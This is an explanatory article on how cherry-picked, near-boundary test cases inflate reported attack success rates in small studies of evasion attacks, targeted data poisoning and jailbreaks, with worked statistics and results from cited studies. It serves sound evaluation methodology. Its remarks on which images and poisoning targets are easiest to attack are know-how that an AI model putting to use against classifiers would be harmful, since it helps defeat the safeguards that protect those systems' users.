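# Cherry-picked cases in small attack studies: how they inflate success rates, and how to test and report honestly

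## What a small attack study measures

An attack study measures how often an attack on an AI system works. The experimenters collect test cases, run the attack on them, count the successes and report a percentage, called the attack success rate. Researchers and companies use these rates to argue that one system is safer than another, that a defence helped, or that a new attack beats an old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the rates often cannot support those conclusions.

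Suppose a team tries a new attack on 20 images, fools an image classifier on 18 of them, and reports a 90% success rate. That is the rate for those 20 images, and readers can't tell from it alone how often the attack would work on the other photographs the classifier handles. The rate for those could be close to 90%, but if the team picked images that the classifier was already close to getting wrong, it could be 30%, or 5%.

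Attack studies cover several kinds of attack. An evasion attack slightly alters an input so that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, puts it in the wrong one. A targeted poisoning attack tampers with part of a model's training data so that the trained model gets one or a few chosen items wrong. A jailbreak is a request worded so that a language model complies when it should refuse. All three appear in the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025).

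### The parts of an attack success rate

A case is one thing the experimenters try the attack on, such as an image, a poisoning target or a harmful request. The case population is every case the study's claim applies to, and it is nearly always larger than the set of tested cases. The attack success rate is the share of tested cases on which the attack succeeded, so its denominator is the number of cases, not the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues find the name misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, when the figure is a fraction of goals. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly recommends that evaluations of classifiers check whether any of the attacks succeeded on each example, instead of averaging the results of each attack separately.

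When success is counted by case, the attempt budget matters, meaning the number of tries, variants or samples the attack gets on each case. *Guessing Smart* (2018) tested an existing attack on 1,000 randomly selected photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and counted a success whenever the attack found a small enough alteration. The success rate on these photographs was 1% after 500 queries to the classifier and 33% after 15,000. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without its attempt budget. With language models, even repeating the original request unchanged can raise the rate a lot.

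A study also needs a judge to decide whether each attempt succeeded. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. For an attack on a classifier, it usually only has to check whether the label changed. Jailbreaks are harder to judge, and judges count some failures as successes and some successes as failures. If α is the true probability of success, the expected reported rate is the judge's hit rate times α, plus its false-alarm rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have an α of 50% and the judge is correct on about 80% of each system's outputs. The expected reported rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge overcounts successes for the first and undercounts them for the second.

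The baseline rate is the success rate on the same cases with no attack, or with a trivial change such as random noise. If noise alone fools the classifier on 12 of the team's 20 images, the attack's 18 successes are only 6 more than noise achieves. With jailbreaks, a high baseline can also be a sign that some requests were never clearly harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues found in one published set.

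A classifier's decision boundary is the line, in the space of possible inputs, where its answer changes from one class to another. A case's margin is its distance from that line, which experimenters measure directly or through a stand-in such as the model's confidence. A near-boundary case has a small margin, so a small change can flip the classifier's answer. *Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation* (2019) illustrates this with images generated step by step across the line, from class 0 to class 5. The images nearest the line were ambiguous even to people. A language model has only a loose equivalent of this line between complying and refusing. It refuses some requests every time and occasionally answers others without any attack.

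### What the rate estimates

What is an attack success rate a measurement of? Chouldechova and colleagues answer that it is an estimate of α, and that α has no definite value until someone has fixed three things:

- a success criterion, meaning a precise statement of which behaviour counts as undesirable;
- a distribution over goals, which settles what requests (or images, or targets) the claim covers and how often each comes up;
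- the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and what resources and constraints apply.

α is then the probability that a goal drawn from that distribution, attacked under those conditions, ends in a success by that criterion. How many tries count towards one success matters too, since a different attempt budget gives a different α.

No study observes α directly. Studies estimate it by using a finite list of cases in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the criterion. For example, the criterion might be an expert's ruling on whether a response violates a company's policy, while the judge is a script that searches the response for certain strings. The observed rate is a good estimate of α only if the cases represent the distribution well and the judge's verdicts closely match the criterion.

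For the 20 images, the criterion is easy to specify, and the conditions mostly just need to be recorded. The distribution is harder, because the team may never have chosen one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a distribution with a clear meaning, the harmful requests that people actually send to a deployed system, and contrast it with prompt lists whose developers followed fairly arbitrary heuristics. Real attackers probably pick easy targets rather than drawing them at random, which makes the choice of target part of the attack. α should therefore describe an attacker who gets to choose, and the team has to state this in the study.

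Their comparison with medicine makes the gap between the tested cases and the rest easier to see. They imagine a team that tests a new jailbreak against an existing one on the same system and gets success rates of 65% and 40%. Next to this they set a randomised trial in which 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on standard care. That 65 is more than 40 is a descriptive statement. It concerns the patients in the trial, or the attacks that the team ran, and it holds whatever is true of anyone else. "The new treatment keeps more patients alive" is an inference, which reaches from the participants to a wider population of patients. (To call the treatment superior goes further again, since side effects and cost also count.)

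Randomisation in a clinical trial decides who gets which treatment, but it does not make the participants typical. A trial that enrolled only people with mild disease could report excellent survival in both groups, and a doctor would be wrong to expect the same for a severely ill patient. Near-boundary cases create the same problem in attack studies because they are easier to attack. If an attack succeeds on 90% of test cases chosen this way, it would be wrong to conclude that it has a 90% success rate in general.

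NIST's *New Report*, which introduced a statistical guide for ordinary AI benchmarks in February 2026, also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because the questions count as a sample. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

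### Chance error and selection error

Even with a perfect judge, the observed rate can differ from α because of chance error or selection error. Chance error occurs when a random sample of, say, 20 images happens to include a larger share of easy ones than the population does. Selection error comes from a selection rule, stated or not, that favours some cases over others. Statisticians usually call these sampling error and sampling bias. *A Survey on Sampling and Profiling over Big Data* (2020) attributes sampling error purely to chance in a random sample, and sampling bias to a sample that was not random.

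Chance error shrinks as the number of cases grows, and quadrupling the cases roughly halves it. If the team drew its 20 images at random and the attack succeeded on 18, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from about 70% to 97%. With 180 successes in 200 random images, it runs from about 85% to 93%.

Suppose instead that the team chose images on which the classifier had low confidence. It extends the study to 200 images by the same rule and gets 180 successes. The interval is again 85% to 93%, but the rate for the whole population could still be 30%, because adding images chosen the same way narrows the interval without removing the selection bias.

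Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out the general form of this for surveys. He compares random sampling to tasting a well-stirred soup, where one spoonful gives the flavour however large the pot. When the sample isn't random, the error of its average is exactly the product of three factors: the correlation between a unit's value and its presence in the sample, a term that falls as the sample covers more of the population, and the spread of the values. Even a tiny correlation can ruin the estimate. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng's survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, estimate his vote share no better than a simple random sample of about 400.

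It might look as though extra cases should help here too, because they reduce the coverage term. But if the selection rule keeps favouring the same kind of case to the same degree, the correlation grows to match and the bias stays where it was. (A rule that takes the easiest cases first does weaken once it runs out of easy ones. A study of 20 cases seldom gets that far.)

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, show the effect on AI data. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated their satisfaction with language models' responses from 1 to 100. Since every response has a rating, the true averages are known. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to be included as the others, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. Over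 100 repetitions, the bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. A factor of two is a mild preference, and someone who picks 20 images by hand out of thousands can easily apply a much stronger one.

Better statistics on the same 20 outcomes will not correct selection error. Kawano and colleagues point out that the collected labels alone are not enough to check either the selection or a correction for it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a toolkit for small-sample evaluation, but it explicitly assumes that the user has already collected the results and leaves the creation of the test set to other work. Assessing selection error requires finding out how the cases were chosen.

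### Why small studies run into both

Testing each case costs money and takes time. According to Kawano and colleagues, running a single language model through HELM, a major benchmark suite, can cost $9,337 in fees, even without an attack. Attacks add to the expense. Poisoned data has no effect until a model trains on it, so a new poisoning target generally requires a new round of training. In one jailbreak comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine, one method runs 500 optimisation steps for every request. Studies therefore stay small, which leaves their results with a large chance error.

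Researchers who test only a few cases tend to pick them by hand. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reviewed earlier poisoning experiments and found some that used a single initialisation of the model throughout, and some that tested against "one single target image". With one target and one model, the success rate can only be 0% or 100%. In their own benchmark, they picked the target image and the training images to be altered at random for each trial, and averaged the results over 100 trials. The earlier choices need not have been dishonest, because a first experiment often aims only to show that an attack can work at all, and a well-chosen example is enough for that.

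The tested cases are often also development cases, meaning the team used them to build or tune the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues separate "in-sample" rates, computed on the requests used to construct the attack, from "transfer" rates, computed on other requests. Both are called attack success rates. A team with thousands of cases can set some aside for testing, but a team with 20 probably needed all of them to get the attack working.

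Tuning raises the reported success rate even when all the versions are equally good, because the team reports whichever one happened to score highest. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures this effect in a simulation with 50 candidates of equal quality. One method of scoring the winner overstated its quality by 4.29 percentage points on average, and the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 49.3% of the time. A team that tries ten versions of an attack on the same 20 images and reports the best one is also selecting the top scorer, but with far fewer cases.

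## How easy cases raise the success rate

### Why a near-boundary case flips

Suppose a classifier's input is a single number, a point on a line. The classifier answers "cat" for points below 0 and "dog" for points above it, so 0 is the decision boundary. An evasion attack may move a point by at most 2, because people would notice a larger change. A dog at 0.5 has a margin of 0.5, and the attack easily pushes it to the cat side. The attack can move a dog at 7 only as far as 5, where the classifier still answers "dog". The attack is equally strong in both cases, but the first dog starts closer to the boundary.

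The same rule holds for real images, which have thousands of dimensions. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines the margin of an input as the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. An attack limited to changes up to some fixed size can succeed only on cases whose margin is no larger than that. If the attack always found a working change when one existed, its success rate would be the share of cases with margins that small. If that share is a fifth of the case population, the true rate is 20%, but a team that takes all its test cases from that fifth reports 100%.

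Real attacks do fail, especially when the attacker can only query the classifier and has to search for a way across the boundary. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) ran many such attacks on ImageNet photographs and sorted the photographs by how many queries each one took. Some photographs defeated every attack or took a very large number of queries. The paper also mapped the classifier's answers around a few easy and hard photographs. The hard ones were far from the boundary, while the easy ones were close to it or had fragments of several other classes nearby. Because the maps cover only selected photographs and don't measure distances, they illustrate the idea that easy cases lie near the boundary more than they test it. They do suggest that cases near the boundary also use less of the attempt budget.

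In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker cannot alter the target image, so they tamper with the training data to move the model's decision boundary. The boundary doesn't have to move as far if the target is already near it. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports success rates for 20 photographs of aeroplanes, each attacked with altered images of frogs. The rates varied widely, which suggests that success depended more on the photograph than on the two classes.

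### Measuring how easy a case is

The most direct measure of how easy a case is to attack is the smallest change that succeeds. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) uses this measure to define a sample's attackability. Computing the exact margin of a deep network is intractable, but the smallest change an attack finds gives an estimate. This estimate can be too large but not too small, since a better attack might find a smaller change.

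Raina and Gales found that images that are easy for one attack tend to be easy for others. They ranked images by the smallest change that let a simple one-step attack succeed, then repeated the ranking with five other attacks. They used three classifiers and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. The rank correlation between the simple attack and each of the others was between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings. So a team that uses a simple attack to find promising images, then tests a stronger attack on them, has probably picked images that are easy for the stronger attack too.

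The result does not hold for text. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, compared two attacks that replace words in film reviews and tweets, and the rank correlations were all below 0.2. They also tried four text attacks on the film reviews. Each attack alone fooled a classifier on 61% to 85% of the reviews it had classified correctly, but at least one of the four worked on 96% to 98% of them. They attribute this to each attack permitting different word substitutions, so a review may be easy to change under one attack but not under another. If a team comparing two attacks chose reviews on which its own attack does well, the choice may inflate that attack's success rate and raise the other's only slightly.

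Finding the smallest change means running an attack on every case, often many times. A measure that needs less computation uses the probabilities the classifier assigns to the classes. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, divide the second-highest probability by the highest. An image with 50% for "dog" and 45% for "wolf" has a ratio of 0.9, and one with 97% and 1% has about 0.01. They made altered images using one classifier and counted how many times these also fooled other classifiers. Across three attacks, the ratio correlated with this count at 0.42 to 0.58 and with the smallest change needed at −0.54 to −0.66. Subtracting the highest probability from 1 worked about as well.

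Such correlations are moderate partly because probabilities describe the classifier's output, while the margin is a distance between inputs. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) draws this distinction for logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. On the line from before, suppose that for one picture "dog" leads "cat" by 4 points and the lead shrinks by 8 points per unit of distance towards the boundary, so the margin is 0.5. For a second picture, the lead is only 2 points but shrinks by 1 point per unit, so the margin is 2. The first picture is a quarter as far from the boundary as the second, even though its lead is larger.

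For some classifiers, the lead (the gap between the top two logits) is still a good guide. Ngnawé and colleagues compared it with estimated margins, mostly on classifiers trained to resist attacks. The correlation was strong for most of these, up to 0.86, but two classifiers were exceptions. The researchers also proved that the lead can perfectly separate vulnerable from safe cases at every size of change only if it ranks all cases in the same order as the margin does. A classifier that wasn't trained to resist attacks may have no safe cases at the usual size of change, and then margins do little to distinguish between its cases.

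A classifier's confidence seems to identify easy images better than hard ones. Raina and Gales trained a small detector to predict which images would be vulnerable on all their classifiers, and compared it with the classifiers' confidence. On CIFAR-100, the detector scored 0.831 out of 1 and confidence scored 0.827. For images that resisted attack on every classifier, the detector scored 0.565 and confidence at best 0.074. Ozbulak and colleagues also found their ratio more reliable for easy images than for hard ones. That is enough to inflate the success rate in a small study, since a team looking for cases where the attack works only needs to find the easy images.

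Poisoning needs a different measure, because the attack changes the model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, use the stability of the prediction during ordinary training with no attack. For CIFAR-10 they trained a classifier 100 times from different random starting points, checked its answer for each image after each of 40 passes through the training data, and recorded the share of correct answers. Their reasoning is that an image whose predicted class keeps changing during training is already near a boundary. They give three photographs of cars as examples:

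| Share of correct answers without an attack | Success rate of the poisoning attack |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 22% |
| 67.8% | 90% |
| 2.8% | 99% |

The last car shows why easiness and the baseline rate belong together. The classifier got this photograph wrong nearly every time before anyone had poisoned anything, so much of the 99% may owe little to the attack. (The attacker did have to obtain particular wrong classes, which is harder than obtaining any wrong answer.)

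The classifier's confidence at the end of training did not separate easy cases from hard ones. Xu and colleagues compared aeroplane photographs whose predictions had been very stable during training with less stable ones on which the finished classifier was still over 98% confident. Average confidence was 99.85% for the stable photographs and 99.99% for the others, yet the attack succeeded in 47% of trials on the stable photographs and 91% on the others. But stability did not track difficulty consistently on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The team attributes this to classifiers that had not learned the classes well enough.

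### How much the selection adds

The inflation depends on the probability s that the attack succeeds on each case and the probability w that the selection rule includes that case in the study. In the simple picture with the line, s is always 0 or 1. It falls between 0 and 1 when the outcome depends on something random, such as the starting point of the attack's search, the initialisation of a model that has to be retrained, or the sampling of a language model's response.

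Write E for the average over the whole case population. The true rate is E[s], since every case counts equally. In the study, each case contributes in proportion to its chance of being there, so the expected reported rate is E[ws] / E[w]. The inflation is the difference:

E[ws] / E[w] − E[s] = (E[ws] − E[w]E[s]) / E[w] = Cov(w, s) / E[w]

Cov(w, s), the covariance of w and s, is positive if cases that are more likely than average to be selected also tend to be more likely than average to succeed. This formula gives the average error over all the samples the rule could have produced, whereas Meng's formula for surveys gives the error of one actual sample.

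If the selection rule is unrelated to success, the covariance is zero and the selection adds no bias. For example, a team could take the first 20 photographs in a file if the file's order is unrelated to how easy the photographs are. The covariance is also zero if every case has the same s, because the choice of cases then makes no difference. Choosing hard cases makes the covariance negative, and the reported rate is too low.

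Suppose a population of 1,000 images has three strata, or groups of similar difficulty. The attack succeeds with probability 0.9 on the 100 images near the decision boundary, 0.5 on the 300 at a middle distance and 0.1 on the 600 far away. One attempt on each image would yield 90 + 150 + 60 = 300 successes on average, so the true success rate is 30%.

A team that tests 20 near-boundary images can expect 18 successes and a reported rate of 90%, which is the result in the earlier example.

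Few teams would choose quite so narrowly. Suppose the team picks by hand and ends up with some images from every stratum:

| Stratum | Images | s | Expected in a random 20 | Picked by hand | w when picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the boundary | 100 | 0.9 | 2 | 12 | 0.12 |
| Middle | 300 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Far | 600 | 0.1 | 12 | 2 | 0.0033 |

The expected number of successes is now 10.8 + 3 + 0.2 = 14, which makes the reported rate 70%. The formula gives the same answer. The average of w is 20/1,000 = 0.02, and the average of ws is 14/1,000 = 0.014. The covariance is therefore 0.014 − 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.008, and the inflation is 0.008 / 0.02 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points. Adding this to the true rate of 30% gives 70%.

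The hand-picked set might look varied, since it contains easy, middling and hard images. But a near-boundary image was 36 times as likely to be in it as a distant one. Even equal numbers from each stratum would give an expected 50%, because the near-boundary images would still make up a third of the study and only a tenth of the population. (A team that knows the sizes of the strata can correct for this by weighting.)

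Testing more images chosen by the same rule does not reduce the inflation. With 100 images in the same proportions, every w is five times as large. This multiplies both the covariance and E[w] in the formula by five, so the inflation stays at 40 points.

The attack's strength also affects the inflation, because it changes how much s varies between cases. Xu and colleagues varied the amount of poisoned data in attacks on photographs of dogs. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 96% of trials with the most stable photographs and 99% with the least stable, so picking targets could hardly have changed the result. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26% and 66%. A selection rule that barely matters for a strong attack can therefore be badly misleading when the attack is weak.

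### Choosing cases after seeing the results

Suppose the team instead chooses its cases after running the attack. It tries the attack once on all 1,000 images and keeps the 300 or so that worked: about 90 from near the boundary, 150 from the middle and 60 from far away. The success rate on these is 100%, as it would be for any attack that works at least once. At the same 30% success rate, a team that wants 20 successful examples needs to try about 67 images, and it leaves the 47 or so failures out of its paper.

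If the team runs the attack again on the 300 images, and the second run is independent of the first, it can expect 90 × 0.9 + 150 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.1 = 162 successes, a rate of 54%. In general, when a team keeps only the cases that succeeded once, each case's chance of selection is proportional to its success probability s, so the expected rate on re-running is E[s²] / E[s], here 0.162 / 0.30. On fresh cases drawn at random from the population, the team can expect a rate of 30%.

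The success rate falls from 100% to 54% because some images succeeded by luck the first time. The 60 distant images in the set each had only a 10% chance of success, so most of them fail on the second run. This is regression to the mean. The rate is still 24 points above 30% because the images that succeeded are easier than average. Re-running the same cases doesn't correct for this, so it is no substitute for testing fresh ones.

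A stricter pilot inflates the re-run's success rate further. If the team keeps only images on which the attack worked twice in a row, the expected success rate on a third run is about 69%, but the attack would still succeed on 30% of fresh images.

How far the success rate falls on a re-run depends on whether success varies by chance or by image. If the attack had the same 30% chance of working on each of the 1,000 images, the original successes would be luck, and the rate would fall to about 30%. If the attack instead always works on 300 images and never on the other 700, the re-run gives 100% again, which a team could easily mistake for confirmation that the attack works in general.

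Some studies are close to that second extreme. Xu and colleagues used eight random initialisations for each poisoning attack on a model trained from scratch, but only one trial per attack when they adapted an existing model, since its initialisation is mostly fixed. A repeat would largely have reproduced the first result. With language models, how much repeated tries differ depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated single-try success probabilities for each of 100 harmful requests. As the temperature rose, the average stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the individual probabilities became far more varied. This may be because at low temperatures a model gives nearly the same response each time, so most requests succeed on every try or on none. If so, repeating successful requests at a low temperature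 would be a poor test of whether the team had picked easy ones.

### How it happens without intent

The most common way to inflate a success rate is to reuse development cases as test cases. Cases where an attack never works are frustrating and show little about whether a fix has helped, so a team debugging the attack drops them and continues with cases where it sometimes works. Suppose the team tries its first version on 67 of the images above, keeps the 20 or so successes for tuning, and then reports the tuned attack's success rate on those. Even if the tuning achieved nothing, the expected rate would be 54% instead of 30%. If the tuning did help, it may have helped mainly on the images it used, which would raise the reported rate further.

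Teams also drop failures as invalid, for example when a training run crashes, a search does not start, or a response comes back garbled. This can inflate the success rate even when each exclusion seems reasonable, because people tend to look for faults when an attempt fails and not when it succeeds. In the population of 1,000, discarding half of the 700 failures and none of the 300 successes raises the reported rate to 300/650, or 46%. Removing the same share of successes and failures would leave it at 30%.

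Some exclusions of this kind are harmless in context and openly stated. Zheng and colleagues disclosed that their graph of the queries needed for each photograph left out photographs for which certain attacks could not find a starting point, since these had no sensible query count to plot. But a reader who used the number of plotted photographs as the denominator of a success rate would leave out failures.

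An eligibility filter decides which cases can enter the study. If a filter removed the 600 distant images and the team drew 20 at random from the remaining 400, the expected success rate would be 60%, and the team could still truthfully call its sample random. One plausible filter keeps only cases on which an older attack succeeded, so that the team can test whether a new attack succeeds with fewer queries. For images, these cases are likely to be easy for the new attack too, because rank correlations between attacks are high.

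Filters can also lower the rate. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only photographs that all seven of their classifiers labelled correctly, which left 19,025, or about 38% of the ImageNet validation set. This was reasonable because a photograph that a classifier already gets wrong would count as a success for any attack, but the filter probably also removed many near-boundary cases. Xu and colleagues similarly excluded 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class in one analysis, because the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted. In both studies, the results apply only to the cases that passed the filter.

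A less obvious way to inflate the success rate is to choose the easiest wrong class as the target, which works even if the images are selected at random. In a targeted attack, a case is an image paired with the answer the attacker wants, so each CIFAR-10 image offers nine cases. Xu and colleagues found that for photographs of ships, the average success rate was 67% with the hardest wrong class and 93% with the easiest.

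A retry procedure can also select easy cases automatically. When an attack failed in the experiments by Ozbulak and colleagues, they chose another wrong class and tried again on the same photograph, up to five times. Avoiding difficult combinations made sense because they were looking for the smallest change that would turn each photograph into a successful example. In a study of how often an attack can produce a particular wrong answer, the same procedure would record one success for the photograph and leave out up to four failures.

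## How large the inflation has been

The 40 points of inflation in the worked example came from invented numbers, but researchers have measured the gap in success rates between easy and ordinary cases on real data. Depending on the attack and the model, a study that tested only the easy cases would have overstated the rate by 3 to more than 50 percentage points. These figures show how much a selection rule could inflate a result, not how much any particular published study was inflated. Measuring that would require knowing how the study's team chose its cases and then running the attack on others.

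### Easy and hard photographs

Ozbulak and colleagues published a large comparison on ImageNet photographs in 2021. Its seven classifiers are now dated, ranging from AlexNet, from 2012, to two vision transformers that were new at the time, ViT-B and the larger ViT-L. The success rates are for transfer, meaning that a photograph altered to fool one classifier also fools another. Seven classifiers make 42 pairs, counting each direction separately. The team used three common attacks, PGD, CW and MI-FGSM, on the 19,025 photographs that all seven classifiers had labelled correctly.

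They then sorted the photographs by their probability ratio, which is higher when the classifier is less sure. They counted the tenth with the highest ratios, about 1,900 photographs, as the easiest to attack, and the tenth with the lowest as the hardest. This roughly imitates a team that picks images on which the classifier looks doubtful.

For photographs altered on ViT-L and tested on ViT-B, PGD succeeded on 67.2% of all photographs, 86.0% of the easiest tenth and 52.6% of the hardest tenth. A study restricted to the easiest tenth would have reported a rate about 19 points too high. CW succeeded on 26.7% of all photographs, 56.9% of the easiest tenth and 12.3% of the hardest tenth, so the same restriction would have more than doubled the reported rate.

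This pair is an unusual one, however. Its 67.2% is the highest PGD rate of all 42 pairs, which average about 22%. The supplement to the paper gives the easy and hard figures for seven pairs, one for each tested classifier, in each case using the source from which PGD transferred best:

| Altered on | Tested on | All photographs | Easiest tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | AlexNet | 34.2% | 88.2% | 1.7% |
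| AlexNet | SqueezeNet | 47.8% | 94.0% | 5.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 33.6% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 29.4% | 69.2% | 7.4% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 27.7% | 73.2% | 5.4% |
| ViT-L | ViT-B | 67.2% | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| ViT-B | ViT-L | 44.7% | 72.8% | 27.5% |

The pair with the highest average also has the smallest gap between easy and hard photographs. On the other six pairs, testing only the easiest tenth of photographs would have inflated the PGD rate by 28 to 54 points. On AlexNet, a team that tested only those photographs could have reported 88% for an attack that works about a third of the time, while a team that happened to draw only hard ones would have concluded that the attack hardly works.

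Part of the difference between pairs comes from the strength of the attack. MI-FGSM was by far the strongest of the three, with average rates between 64% and 96% on these pairs, and choosing the easiest tenth of photographs raised them by only 3 to 15 points. CW was generally weaker, and the easiest tenth added 29 to 50 points. Strength can't explain all of the difference, because PGD did about equally well on SqueezeNet (47.8%) and ViT-L (44.7%), yet the gap between the easiest and hardest tenths was 88 points on SqueezeNet and 45 on ViT-L. Success on the vision transformers may vary less from photograph to photograph when the attack comes from a similar model, or the ratio may be a poorer guide to which photographs are easy for them.

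Few teams would select this strictly. If a team takes the easiest quarter, the PGD inflation on the seven pairs falls to between 14 and 41 points. If it takes half its photographs from the easiest tenth and draws the other half at random, the expected success rate on AlexNet is the average of 88.2% and 34.2%, about 61%, which is still 27 points too high.

### How much random draws differ

Ozbulak and colleagues report a different finding in their abstract. They drew 1,000 photographs at random from the 19,025, recorded the success rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. The lowest and highest rates differed by up to 12.5 points. They concluded that even random sampling can produce conflicting results.

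The measured range for this pair was 61.7% to 74.0%, or 12.3 points, and chance alone predicts nearly all of it. Suppose every photograph had the same 67.2% chance of success. The success rate in a draw of n photographs then has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.5 points for p = 0.672 and n = 1,000. In 10,000 draws, the highest and lowest rates lie nearly four standard deviations from the average, so the expected distance between them is about 11 points. For a success rate near 50%, it is about 12 points.

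The range also depends on how many times the team repeats the draw. With 100 draws instead of 10,000, it would shrink to about 7 points, even with the same photographs and attack. A researcher who draws one random sample of 1,000 faces much less variation. About 95% of draws fall within 3 points of the average, and the results of two teams that each drew their own 1,000 photographs would rarely differ by more than 4 points.

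The 12.5-point spread would appear even if all the photographs were equally difficult, so it isn't evidence that they differ. The comparison between easy and hard photographs is much better evidence. For all seven pairs, the lowest PGD rate in any draw from the easiest tenth was higher than the highest rate in any draw from the full set. On ViT-B, these rates were 83.2% and 74.0%. At this sample size, choosing easy photographs therefore inflates the rate more than chance did in any of 10,000 draws from the full set.

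At 20 photographs, the effects of chance and selection are closer in size. Random sets of 20 would mostly fall within about 21 points of the 67.2%. Taking all 20 from the easiest tenth shifts the rate consistently upward, by about 19 points.

Some ranges in the supplement are wider than random sampling should produce. The rates for CW on AlexNet run from 6.1% to 18.2%, a span of about 12 points, while random draws from a fixed set of outcomes should span about 8. The CW figures for DenseNet-121 are also identical for the easiest tenth and the easiest quarter of photographs, which looks like a copying error. Individual entries may therefore be unreliable. The gap between easy and hard photographs is more reliable, because it appears for every attack and every pair in the supplement and also under a second way of sorting the photographs.

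### Photographs that noise is enough to change

For the second way, Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise to each photograph, or shifted all its pixel values by the same amount, within the size limit they had set for the attacks. This used no attack or probabilities, and it changed at least one classifier's answer on 9,615 of the 19,025 photographs, or about half.

Half is a high figure for random noise, but each photograph had many chances to count towards it. A photograph counted if any of three kinds of change altered the answer of any of seven classifiers. When a change had no effect, the team tried again, with up to five attempts for one kind of noise and eleven for the other, and they tried every permitted shift in pixel values. The rates for single classifiers are lower and vary widely. Gaussian noise, the most effective of the three changes, altered the answer on 36% of photographs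 for SqueezeNet, 19% for AlexNet, 11% for VGG-16, 6% for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and 3% for the two vision transformers.

These are baseline rates, and for the older classifiers they change what the attack results mean. Photographs that PGD had altered on SqueezeNet fooled AlexNet 23% of the time, but Gaussian noise fooled it 19% of the time, so the attack itself added little. It added much more on ViT-B, where the rate was 3% for noise and 67% for PGD using ViT-L.

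The noise also sorts the photographs into two groups of nearly equal size, the 9,615 whose answer changed at least once and the 9,410 whose answer never did. PGD did better on the first group for all 42 pairs:

| Altered on | Tested on | Noise changed an answer | Noise never changed an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | SqueezeNet | 75% | 24% |
| ViT-L | AlexNet | 55% | 13% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 53% | 17% |
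| ViT-L | ViT-B | 81% | 53% |

The last row is the most informative because noise hardly ever changed ViT-B's answers. Nearly all the photographs in the first group were there because noise had changed another classifier's answer, most often SqueezeNet's or AlexNet's, yet they were still 28 points easier to attack on ViT-B. Much of what makes a photograph easy to attack therefore seems to carry over between classifiers. A team that chose its photographs using an old, small model could inflate its results on a newer one without having looked at how the newer one behaved.

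The easiest photographs also needed alterations about a third smaller than the hardest ones did. Among the PGD successes on ViT-B, the average straight-line distance between the original and altered images was 5.21 for the easiest tenth of photographs and 7.71 for the hardest tenth.

### Data poisoning targets

Poisoning results can vary even more from case to case, because the attacker is trying to change the answer for one chosen image. The 20 aeroplanes in *MetaPoison* were an early sign of this. Xu and colleagues (2025, revised September 2026) measured the variation on a larger scale. They paired each of the first 100 aeroplane photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set with each of the nine wrong classes. For each of these 900 pairs, they ran eight trials from different random initialisations, with 1% of the training data poisoned.

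The average success rate was 78.94%, but few pairs were close to it. The attack succeeded in all eight trials on 528 pairs (58.67%) and in fewer than 40% of trials on 157 pairs (17.44%).

Could eight trials per pair produce such a spread by luck? If every pair had the same 78.94% chance of success, about 15% of them would succeed eight times out of eight, and only about 1% would succeed three times or fewer. The real shares are roughly four times and thirteen times as large, so the pairs do differ in difficulty. (Eight successes don't prove that a target always falls. One with a true success probability of 90% gets through eight trials without a failure 43% of the time.)

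A team that picked 20 targets from those 528 pairs could report a 100% success rate, 21 points too high. The inflation can't exceed that, because the attack already works on most targets. The error would be larger for someone who relied on the reported rate for one of the 157 hard pairs, where the attack fails in most trials.

The team predicted which targets are hard using the stability score from the previous section, which they call ergodic prediction accuracy. It is the share of 100 ordinary training runs in which the model classifies an image correctly. For every class, they attacked the 50 most stable and 50 least stable test images, again with all nine wrong classes and eight trials, for 72,000 attacks in total. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the most stable images and 93.83% on the least stable.

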